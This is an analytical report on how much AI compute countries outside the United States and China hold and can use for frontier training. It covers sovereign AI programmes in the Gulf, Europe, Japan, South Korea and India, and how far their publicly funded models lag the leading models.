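Countries outside the United States and China hold perhaps 14 to 18 percent of the world's AI compute but do almost no frontier training. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training compute of each year's notable models in Epoch AI's database, dividing joint models equally between their countries. The United States and China now account for nearly all of it. The chart leaves out models without a published estimate, but including them probably wouldn't change the result much, since the largest developers are among the most secretive.

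One reason for the gap is that most AI compute, in any country, is used for purposes other than frontier AI development. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together use less than half of the world's total, an estimate that applies mainly to American-owned chips. As Epoch AI explains, the big cloud companies rent chips to many kinds of customers. Google and Meta also use large numbers of chips to choose the advertisements and posts that people see. A national data centre that serves hospitals and banks may be worth having, but its chips add to the country's total without helping to develop a frontier model.

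Ownership figures can understate how much compute a developer has available. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates of how much compute the leading developers use for research, training and answering queries. A developer in a middle power could also rent chips abroad. That might be enough to train a good model, though it would do little to make access to compute more secure.

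The most useful figure for frontier training is how much compute one developer can put on one job. National totals are a poor substitute because they may combine hundreds of small sites. The size of the largest single data centre is a closer substitute. In Epoch AI's records, the largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025. If the largest site's capacity has kept doubling every seven months, it is now about 1.7 million H100 equivalents.

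The computing power of the largest AI training site is growing about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the world's total, which grew 2.6-fold in the past year. The largest site's share of all AI compute is therefore rising. A country whose computing power grows only as fast as the world's total will fall behind the largest training sites.

A small national share can nonetheless be enough for one large run. One percent of the early-2026 total was about 150,000 H100-equivalents. If a developer had all of them in one cluster and achieved 25 percent of their peak speed, 10²⁶ operations would take

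10²⁶ ÷ (150,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25) ≈ 2.7 million seconds,

or about a month. Several middle powers could plausibly assemble that much compute for a while. They would still need other chips for experiments and for serving customers.

### How fast a share shrinks

A country's share of the world's AI computing capacity falls whenever the world total grows faster than the country's own capacity. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown an average of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a one-time purchase equal to 1 percent of world capacity falls to about 0.3 percent after one year and 0.09 percent after two, even if every chip still works.

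The capacity added each quarter was growing roughly 6-fold a year in 2023, according to Epoch AI, but more recently it has grown 2.5-fold a year. Emberson's figure of 3.3-fold is for the total stock, not new purchases. The two rates converge if purchases keep growing steadily, and the 2.6-fold rise in total capacity over the past year suggests that they nearly have. A rate of 2.5 is therefore a better guide to the next few years than 3.3. Even at that rate, the purchase would lose 60 percent of its share in the first year.

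To hold a fixed share s, a country must buy the same share of everything the world adds. If the stock is S and grows by a factor g each year, it has to buy

s × (g − 1) × S

in the first year, and g times as much in each year that follows. The table starts from a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents and assumes that nobody retires old chips.

| | World stock grows 3.3-fold a year | World stock grows 2.5-fold a year |
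|---|---|---|
| Share left from a 1% purchase after one year | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| After two years | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| After three years | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| H100-equivalents to buy to stay at 1%, first year | 345,000 | 225,000 |
| Second year | 1.1 million | 560,000 |
| Third year | 3.8 million | 1.4 million |

The planned French campus would hold about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. At $38 billion, the cost of a typical one-gigawatt site, that is roughly $30,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, staying at 1 percent in the slower case would cost about $7 billion in the first year, $17 billion in the second and $42 billion in the third. The later figures are too high because chips will provide more computing power for the money, but the price of computing power would have to fall by 60 percent a year for spending to stay flat.

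Rapid growth in the world's stock of AI chips also makes it easier for latecomers to catch up. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60 percent of it is under a year old, so a country loses little by having bought nothing in 2023. Starting from zero, it could hold 5 percent of the world's compute a year later by buying 8 percent of that year's new chips. At the beginning of 2026, this would have meant buying about 2 million H100-equivalents for perhaps $60 billion. A rich state could do that once, but to keep its share it would then have to buy 5 percent of a much larger output every year.

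Money may not be enough to get the chips. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production is limiting the build-out, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. A government that wants 2 million H100-equivalents therefore has to take them from another buyer, most likely an American company that has already placed a large order. Broadcom alone shipped that much computing power in Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. CNAS adds that the shortage gives the United States more leverage and more reason to direct every chip to its highest-value use. That could make it harder to get permission for large foreign purchases.

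### Europe and the rest of the world to 2031

If a region starts with share s of the world's computing power, and its stock grows by a factor r each year while the world's grows by a factor g, its share after n years is s × (r ÷ g)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the five years from early 2026, assuming the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. Europe starts at 5 percent, the upper limit in MUFG's chart. The last column covers every country outside the United States and China, including those in Europe, and starts at the 18 percent in the customs data.

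| Yearly growth of the region's stock | European Union in 2031 | All countries outside the US and China in 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 2-fold | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| 2.5-fold | 5% | 18% |
| 3-fold | 12% | 45% |

Even if Europe doubled its computing power every year for five years, its share of the world total would still fall by two-thirds. The scenario in the table's bottom row would require a near reversal of the present trend, since the American share of new chips seems to be rising. If the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, Europe would be left with about 3 percent of it even if its own stock tripled every year.

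Announced projects suggest which row to expect. To keep 5 percent, the European Union would need about 12 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. The four large French sites in Epoch AI's table, all planned for that year, would together supply about 2.4 million. Europe would need about four more programmes of that size, all finished on time. Other European countries also have plans, and the table is far from complete. Epoch AI's newer collection, *AI data centers*, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, a larger share than the cluster data ever covered.

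Outside Europe, the United States and China, the largest plans in the cluster table are in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and India. Together with the four French sites, they come to about 35 million H100-equivalents by 2031, which would be 2.4 percent of the world's stock if that stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The Abu Dhabi campus accounts for more than half, so most of this capacity would be at a site that American companies help to run. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes AI infrastructure as a joint project in which democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Adding allied countries' chips to America's makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but the combined total can't show whether any ally has gained capacity of its own.

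All these plans are uncertain. Epoch AI estimated the size of many sites from their stated electricity supply and a guess at how efficient chips will be when the sites open, and it describes some of the dates as very rough guesses. The Federal Reserve charts planned clusters to 2030 but leaves out China because it lacks information about projects there, so its chart can't be used to work out world shares. It also assigns smaller projects with no stated date to 2030, which may overstate that year's growth.

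The planned sites' share of the world's AI computing power may depend most on how fast the world total grows. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for Abu Dhabi, one gigawatt supports about 4 million H100-equivalents. At that efficiency, growth of 2.5-fold a year until 2031 would require about 370 gigawatts for AI. Growth of 3.3-fold a year would require nearly 1,500 gigawatts, more than all the power stations in the United States can generate today. Unless chips become much more efficient than Epoch AI assumes, growth will probably slow, which would increase the share held by countries whose sites are already under way. If the world total only doubles each year, the planned sites would hold about 7 percent of it in 2031, including 4 percent in Abu Dhabi.

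## What governments have funded and what has been delivered

Those shares depend on governments and their partners building what they have announced, and by late 2026 they had built little of it. The Emirates had two finished buildings on a campus planned for five gigawatts. Saudi Arabia had some chips serving customers and much larger plans, and the European Union's biggest programme had only reached the tender stage. South Korea had already trained a large model on a far smaller cluster. CNAS's Sovereign AI Index is the obvious place to start, though it is a better guide to what governments intend than to what they have received.

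### What gets a project into the index

The August 2026 version of the CNAS index lists 185 projects. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a CNAS commentary on the same data, counts 184 in 67 countries. An earlier version of the index had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Most of the increase is probably new activity, since governments launched 41 projects in the first half of 2026, but the count also rises when researchers find older projects.

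CNAS's index counts a sovereign AI project only if it has material public support, which can be land, tax credits or computing time as well as money. That support must be based on a document, such as a law, contract, grant or memorandum of understanding. Any infrastructure must be inside the country or region. The index excludes the United States and China, projects that predate December 2022, laws not backed by investment, and routine purchases of commercial AI services.

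CNAS deliberately set a low financial threshold for counting a project, reasoning that a higher one would confuse a country's wealth with its ambition. Where the budget is public, an infrastructure project needs at least $2 million of government money, and a model or dataset needs $250,000. Where it isn't, CNAS judges from the hardware or the size of the model. A $4.2 million computing grant at the University of Cape Town and the $3.54 billion Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud therefore each count as one project. The Cape Town grant would buy roughly 140 H100-equivalents at about $30,000 each.

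CNAS can also list European projects more than once, because it gives a regional programme one entry and adds separate entries for member states that host a facility under it. A count by region therefore partly reflects how governments organise their programmes.

Infrastructure makes up 59 percent of the projects, models 32 percent and data 9 percent. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it accounted for 80 percent of the projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026. According to CNAS, only a handful of countries have operational programmes in all three areas, among them India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, while 40 percent of the countries in the index have a single project.

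### Where the money is, and what kind of money it is

The ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of the AI investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds of the total. Outside the top ten, national totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars, roughly what MiniMax or Z.ai spent in 2025.

India has the most projects, with 11, but it isn't one of the two countries that dominate the spending. The ten countries with the most projects have nearly 40 percent of the total, while the ten biggest spenders account for 90 percent of the disclosed money.

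The CNAS totals mix plans with money already spent, so a government that announces ten years of spending at once will rank above one that pays for the same programme in annual instalments. The figures also cover different periods, follow different accounting rules and aren't adjusted for local prices. The Emirates and Japan may well be the largest spenders, but the index doesn't show how much either has paid.

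More than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies take part in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

Between April and August 2026, the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent. The rise may not reflect growing independence, because entries can leave out foreign chip suppliers. The entry for A.X K1, the South Korean model, names only Korean partners, although the consortium trained it on Nvidia H200 chips. The entry for 1HealthAI, a Spanish health-computing centre, lists only Spanish and EU partners and doesn't specify any chips, but the centre will probably choose an American supplier. The 37 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of independent projects,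 and the true share may be much lower.

The index is good evidence that sovereign AI has spread to about a third of the world's countries and that governments are increasingly buying compute, but it can't show how much of that compute works. The "operational" grade requires only that services be partly available, and an entry can be listed as "in development" before anyone has named the chips, as with 1HealthAI. Measuring delivery requires following individual programmes from announcement to installed machines.

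### The Emirates' five gigawatts

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where work was starting on the first gigawatt of capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, a company controlled by the Emirates' national security adviser, leads the project. The first gigawatt, called the Stargate cluster, is priced at $30 billion.

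Builders had finished two buildings at the UAE–US AI campus by December 2026. They will hold the campus's first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of its planned capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power and cooling before normal operation. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, was also preparing for the next phase. The first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, so the project was close to schedule, although the finished buildings did not mean that chips were working. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna was also close to delivering a separate 100-megawatt centre in Ajman.

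Chip approvals initially lagged behind the buildings. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Humain currently plans 14 megawatts for about 6,000 chips of the same generation. At that rate, 35,000 chips need about 80 megawatts, well short of the 200 that the first two buildings can supply. In July 2026 the United States let G42 and other approved organisations import such chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

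At the same power per chip, 200 megawatts would support about 86,000 chips. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the two buildings would hold about 215,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026. That is a substantial amount for one country and, in principle, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described the one-gigawatt cluster as a way to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. Used this way, the cluster would improve Emirati access to AI more than the country's ability to build it.

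The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has altered the plan for the other four gigawatts. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of a site near an air base that hosts American troops.

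Six people familiar with the UAE's data centre project told Reuters that it would be revised after Iranian attacks, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single campus (The Straits Times, 2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Officials were considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for military data, and defences against missiles and drones. The first phase was expected to go ahead with some added protection. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

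These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the first phase can stay on schedule while planners redesign the rest. Spreading the chips across distant sites would make the country's AI services harder to destroy, but it would also make it harder to use all the chips for one training run, since the sites would have to exchange data over slower links. Nobody has published a cost or a timetable for the revised design.

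Electricity is another constraint. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the original campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. Even with enough power, the campus would depend on American chips.

### Humain's growing targets

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain. In May 2025 NVIDIA announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data center capacity over five years with several hundred thousand chips, starting with 18,000 GB300s. By November the target had risen to as many as 600,000 chips in three years. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* notes that the new plan added sites in the United States, so the larger target is not for Saudi Arabia alone.

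The original targets of 500 megawatts and several hundred thousand chips were also hard to reconcile. Humain's latest plan allows 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 500 megawatts would run only about 160,000 chips. Companies measure a site's power in different ways, which may explain part of the difference. Still, governments could reach quite different conclusions about the same announcement depending on whether they count chips or megawatts.

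The 84-megawatt plan, from October 2026, is much more specific. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists about 6,000 Blackwell chips, which Humain expected to start installing by the end of the year, and about 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips in mid-2027. The Rubin part still depended on final agreements. Humain hasn't said whether these roughly 27,000 chips count towards its earlier targets. If they do, they amount to 4.5 percent of the 600,000.

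Fifty of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is about 15,000 of the chips, which would leave Humain some 12,000 for its own cloud and other customers. The American customer's chips would raise Saudi Arabia's share of compute by territory and bring Humain revenue, but Saudi developers wouldn't necessarily be able to use them.

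Humain has a working system that uses chips from AMD, Nvidia's American competitor. The chips were serving customers by September 2026, and AMD, Cisco and Humain plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). A second supplier gives Humain some protection if Nvidia runs short of chips or changes its priorities, but not against an American export ban, which would cover both companies.

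Other Saudi sites were at earlier stages. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that Humain and its partner DataVolt had begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea. In October Humain was still looking for a contractor to build a 100-megawatt centre in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) values that contract at about $1 billion. A complete site of that size, with chips, costs about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's typical price, so the contract probably covers only about a quarter of the total cost.

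Humain is also borrowing. In November it signed financing deals worth $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). If that money had to cover the full cost, it would buy about 18 megawatts of capacity. Lenders usually cover only part of a project, so the deals may support more, but they are small compared with a target of 600,000 chips.

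Both Gulf states are exposed to changes at Nvidia as well as in Washington. Jensen Huang, who had personally promoted sovereign AI to Gulf leaders, left his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the existing deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to check more carefully how customers use its chips. He also expected fewer splashy announcements, which might narrow the gap between what the region promises and what it delivers.

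### Europe's long route to a tender

The European Commission announced its AI gigafactories in February 2025. It hoped to raise €20 billion for them from public and private sources, and each was to have about 100,000 advanced chips for training very large models. The formal tender to choose who would build them came in July 2026, 17 months later, roughly the time the Emirates took to put up two buildings.

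The delay matters because the largest data centres kept growing in the meantime. A site with 100,000 chips would have been among the world's largest when the Commission announced the plan, but at the pace Epoch AI has measured, the largest data centre grew about fivefold before the tender. Newer chips make up for some of this, since 100,000 chips bought in 2027 will be several times as powerful as 100,000 bought in 2025. But the largest data centre will keep growing while the winners build their sites.

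Europe has a better record with smaller machines. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that the EU helped to fund, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. CNAS also lists a Polish machine with 464 Nvidia chips and a €25 million extension, with 112 AMD processors, to a French supercomputer. Both have been running since 2024. They are useful to researchers, who can apply for time on them, but they are far too small for frontier training.

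The smaller European programmes also have unfinished parts. The Spanish 1HealthAI centre, selected under the EU's AI Factories programme, a forerunner of the gigafactories, has a budget of $97.1 million for a supercomputer, an experimental platform and free support for companies and researchers. European governments can evidently fund and run scientific computers, but they have not yet shown they can do so at the size and speed of a commercial AI company.

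### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan's disclosed spending is similar to the Emirates', but it has attracted less attention, perhaps because Japan has no single campus of comparable size. Its economy ministry subsidises domestic cloud companies that install AI chips, and the Noetra project is due to have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Those chips would need about 90 megawatts, assuming the same power per chip that Humain allows for that generation.

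Noetra could matter more for frontier development than its size suggests. If a Rubin chip counts as eight H100s, the project would have the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, an eighth of the capacity of today's largest site. Running as one cluster at 25 percent of peak speed, these chips could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. A Japanese developer would still need the methods and the experiments behind them, and Japan would still depend on Nvidia for replacement chips.

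In South Korea, by contrast, government grants covered only part of the cost of the A.X K1 model, and SK Telecom bought the chips itself. The consortium built the model in about four months, using fewer than a tenth as many chips as Humain planned for its first Nvidia system, and released the weights for anyone to use. Its members include Rebellions, a Korean AI chip designer, but it trained the model on Nvidia chips.

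A small cluster that researchers can use now may do more for a country's AI industry than a large one that opens in 2028. Training A.X K1 gave South Korea a team with experience of building a large model from scratch, and that experience will remain useful when the chips are out of date. However, A.X K1 adds nothing to South Korea's spending total in the index because its budget has not been disclosed.

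India has spread its effort across 11 projects. Four are infrastructure programmes from the first half of 2026, including one of the country's largest AI clusters. At the Delhi summit in February, developers presented two models, Sarvam and Param2, from projects that CNAS had listed the year before. India has thus turned at least some announcements into working models in about a year, but this doesn't show how much computing power a single Indian developer can use at one time.

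### Beside the spending of American companies

Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to about $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. Some of it pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some pays for data centres abroad. The table converts several public and mixed programmes into days of this spending.

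| Programme or category | Amount | Source of the money | Days of the four companies' 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's November 2026 financing | $667 million | Loans to a state-owned company | 0.3 |
| European public AI contracts, 2013–2024 | $3.7 billion | Public | 2 |
| US public AI contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion | Public | 10 |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion (about $23 billion) | Public and private | 11 |
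| First gigawatt in Abu Dhabi | $30 billion | G42 and partners | 15 |
| Five gigawatts at $38 billion each | $190 billion | Not yet settled | 94 |

The two rows for public contracts come from Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Britain accounted for $1.6 billion of the European total, Germany for $505 million and France for $320 million. Spending has risen recently. Germany, for example, made 40 percent of its commitments in 2024. These figures cover government contracts and are narrower than CNAS's, which include investments by sovereign wealth funds and state-owned companies.

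Comparing European subsidies with Amazon's budget mixes public and private money. The American government spent $20.4 billion on AI over 12 years, about a fourteenth of the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone. Europe's public contracts came to less than a fifth of the American public total, but the gap in private capital is much larger. Even if European governments matched Washington's contracts and grants, Europe would still be far behind in total investment.

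Public money can attract private capital, though, which the size of a subsidy doesn't show. The EU designed its gigafactories to do this, and SK Telecom's own chip purchases are a small example of such private spending. The Gulf states instead invest their wealth for a return, including abroad. The Emirates agreed to put money into Stargate's data centres in the United States as part of the deal that gave them access to American chips, and they have promised €30–50 billion for a campus in France. Some of the largest middle-power spending on AI is therefore adding computing capacity in other countries, including the United States, which already has the most.

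## How good the publicly funded models are

The best publicly funded models from middle powers are well behind both the frontier and the best free models. In August 2026, the top-scoring model in South Korea's national competition got 47 on an index where the leading American model got 63 and a small Chinese model got 52. Governments still get something useful for their money, such as a translator for confidential documents or a team that knows how to train a large model. How much that is worth depends partly on how long American and Chinese companies keep releasing their models' weights for free.

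### Counts, scores and lags

The simplest way to compare countries is to count their models. Using Epoch AI's list of notable models, South Korea's science ministry credited the United States with 59 for 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with 8. These counts can make South Korea look more competitive than it is, because a model counts the same whether it leads the field or trails it by a year. They also depend on which models Epoch AI selects. Poleg found that, measured by training compute, the same list is almost entirely American and Chinese. A count is better evidence of how many teams in a country can train a respectable model. A government can raise the count by funding several teams at once, as South Korea does.

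The South Korean ministry used the Intelligence Index, a composite index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that combines a model's results on several tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Some of the tasks are close to real work. In one test, the model receives thousands of files from a business project and has to produce finished documents. In another, it has to change the code of real open-source software. The tests are almost entirely in English, and the company measures other languages separately, so the index may underrate a model built for Korean or Thai speakers.

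Scores also change when Artificial Analysis changes its tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's newest open-weight model, scored 55 in October 2026, three points behind the leader, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer closed models explain part of the change, but Artificial Analysis had also introduced a new version of the index in between, so August and November scores are not comparable.

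A separate measure, the Progress Index, is meant to get round this. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In its usual form, the probability that a model of ability θ passes a task of difficulty b is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Analysts estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, which works as long as enough models took both the old tests and the new ones. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the similar framework by Ho and colleagues, which Epoch AI calls "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together".

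*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight model by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model matched its score on the Progress Index. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

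Lag is easier to interpret than a score, but it depends on when models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model hadn't changed. The measure also leaves out the leaders' unreleased models.

The choice of tests can affect the measured gap even more. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. A likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests, or that the questions leak into the training data. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Given the larger gap on private tests, three to four months is probably an optimistic estimate of how far the best open-weight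 models trail.

### South Korea's tournament

South Korea announced its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, describes it as a national AI tournament. Consortia led by private companies build models with government support, the science ministry evaluates the models, and the weakest consortia lose their place in the project. The ministry raises the target every six months to keep up with progress in the field.

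In January 2026 the first round eliminated two of the five consortia, those led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, fell short on originality because the ministry had concerns about its use of foreign components and pretrained weights, according to Particle.news' *South Korea Advances LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in Sovereign AI Race*. The ministry then held an extra selection and added a start-up, Motif Technologies, DigitalToday reported.

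SK Telecom's first model, A.X K1, shows how much compute the teams had. The earlier estimate put its pretraining at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of California's threshold, and the hardware figures from CNAS are consistent with that. At their 16-bit peak speed, 1,024 to 1,536 H200 chips could perform 6.4 to 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 73 days. The consortium would have needed 21 to 31 percent of that, which is normal for pretraining.

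Its successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* that the new model's average result on 14 benchmarks was 32 percentage points higher. That is a big improvement in about half a year, but comparing a team's model with its previous one gives little indication of how far the team is from the leaders.

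The second round, in August 2026, gives a better idea of that distance. The ministry withheld the detailed results until Motif complained. The table uses the figures from Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*. To get the total, the ministry divided the Intelligence Index score by four and added the other columns.

| Team and model | Intelligence Index | National benchmark (out of 15) | Experts (out of 35) | Users (out of 25) | Total (out of 100) |
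|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35.0 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage, Solar Open 2 | 37.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31.0 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies, Motif 3 | 47.4 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had by far the highest score on the international index, but it was the team eliminated. Its 16-point lead over LG was worth only 4.1 points in the total, and the votes of 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public more than cancelled it. Motif argued that people who know which company made a model may favour a famous name, and LG and SK Telecom are well known in South Korea. The start-up heads also judged the models through websites that the teams had built, so a plain website could have lowered Motif's score.

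An innocent explanation is also possible, since Motif's strength was in coding and other agent tasks, which an ordinary user might never try. Motif also came last on the national benchmark, which covers Korean language, reliability and safety as well as mathematics and general knowledge. Some in the industry suspected that one of the teams had tuned its model to the index. The ministry asked the testers, who found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026).

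The scoring makes sense for a government that wants a useful national product, but it is hard to defend as a way of finding the developer most likely to reach the frontier, since it eliminated Motif, which was closest. Yet South Korea's stated goal was to reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's best models. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) puts the required score above 57. Motif 3 was ten points short, and SK Telecom's winning model was 22 short. Motif reached 75 percent of the 63 points that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, and the three surviving teams reached between 49 and 59 percent.

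In response, the ministry is considering whether to give its chips to one company instead of dividing them among several. The third round of the tournament will still go ahead around the end of the year and choose two teams, but the ministry hasn't promised to continue the same support for them in 2027.

Concentrating support on one team would help only a little at the present scale. The ministry is raising its support from 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and runs at 25 percent of peak speed, a cluster of 1,000 would take about five years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Any single South Korean team would need many times more chips.

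### How far behind the other countries are

Kimi K3's score gives a rough estimate of how far Motif 3 is behind closed models. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), ten points more than Motif 3 on nearly the same version of the index. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models when its weights came out, so a closed model had probably reached its level by late April. Closed models would have passed Motif 3's lower level before then. That puts Motif 3 more than three months behind in August, and about seven months or more behind in December if Motif hasn't improved it. The other three teams' models scored lower and are further behind.

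For the remaining countries, Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a minimum lag behind closed models. It has the highest score of any open-weight model, and closed models had already reached every lower score by the time they reached its score. Every open-weight model from a middle power was therefore at least 93 days behind on 3 December, and most were probably much further behind.

| Model | Country | Who pays | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
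|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Private company | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | Private company | 177 days |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | Private company with state support until August | About 7 months or more |
| A.X K2, Solar Open 2, K-EXAONE 2.0 | South Korea | Private companies with state support | Longer than Motif 3's |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Private company | At least 93 days |
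| K2 Horizon | United Arab Emirates | Publicly funded university | At least 93 days |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | Public | At least 93 days, probably far more |

Mistral is the best-known developer in the table from outside the United States and China. It is a private company, so its results are weak evidence of what public spending buys. Its newest large model, Mistral Large 4, came out with open weights in October 2026 and scores 26.0 on the newest version of the Intelligence Index (Raschka, 2026).

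That is a large step up from Mistral Medium 3.5, which scores 5 on the same scale in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. But Raschka's breakdown gives the model 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science, so it is weakest at the technical work that matters most for AI research. Mistral describes it as state of the art among open-weight models in cybersecurity, finance and manufacturing, which the general index isn't designed to measure.

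The score of 26 can't be converted into a precise lag, because the new version of the index has little history. At the start of November, only 15 of the 87 models in Raschka's gallery that Artificial Analysis covers had a total score on it. Mistral could be four months behind or well over a year.

Canada's main developer, Cohere, is also private. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), it sells its Command A+ models to businesses that want to keep sensitive data in-house, and has made a deal with the German company Aleph Alpha that strengthens its position in Europe. A company like this can do well without matching the frontier on general tests. Governments can buy from Mistral and Cohere or help them get chips, but it would be wrong to count the two companies' models as products of a national AI programme.

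The Emirati models are much closer to that description. In September 2026 MBZUAI (2026), an AI university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters. It published the training data and code along with the weights. MBZUAI and G42 had earlier made K2-Think by adapting Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, as *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* points out. K2-Think therefore depended on Chinese pretraining, even though the UAE has some of the world's largest planned data centres.

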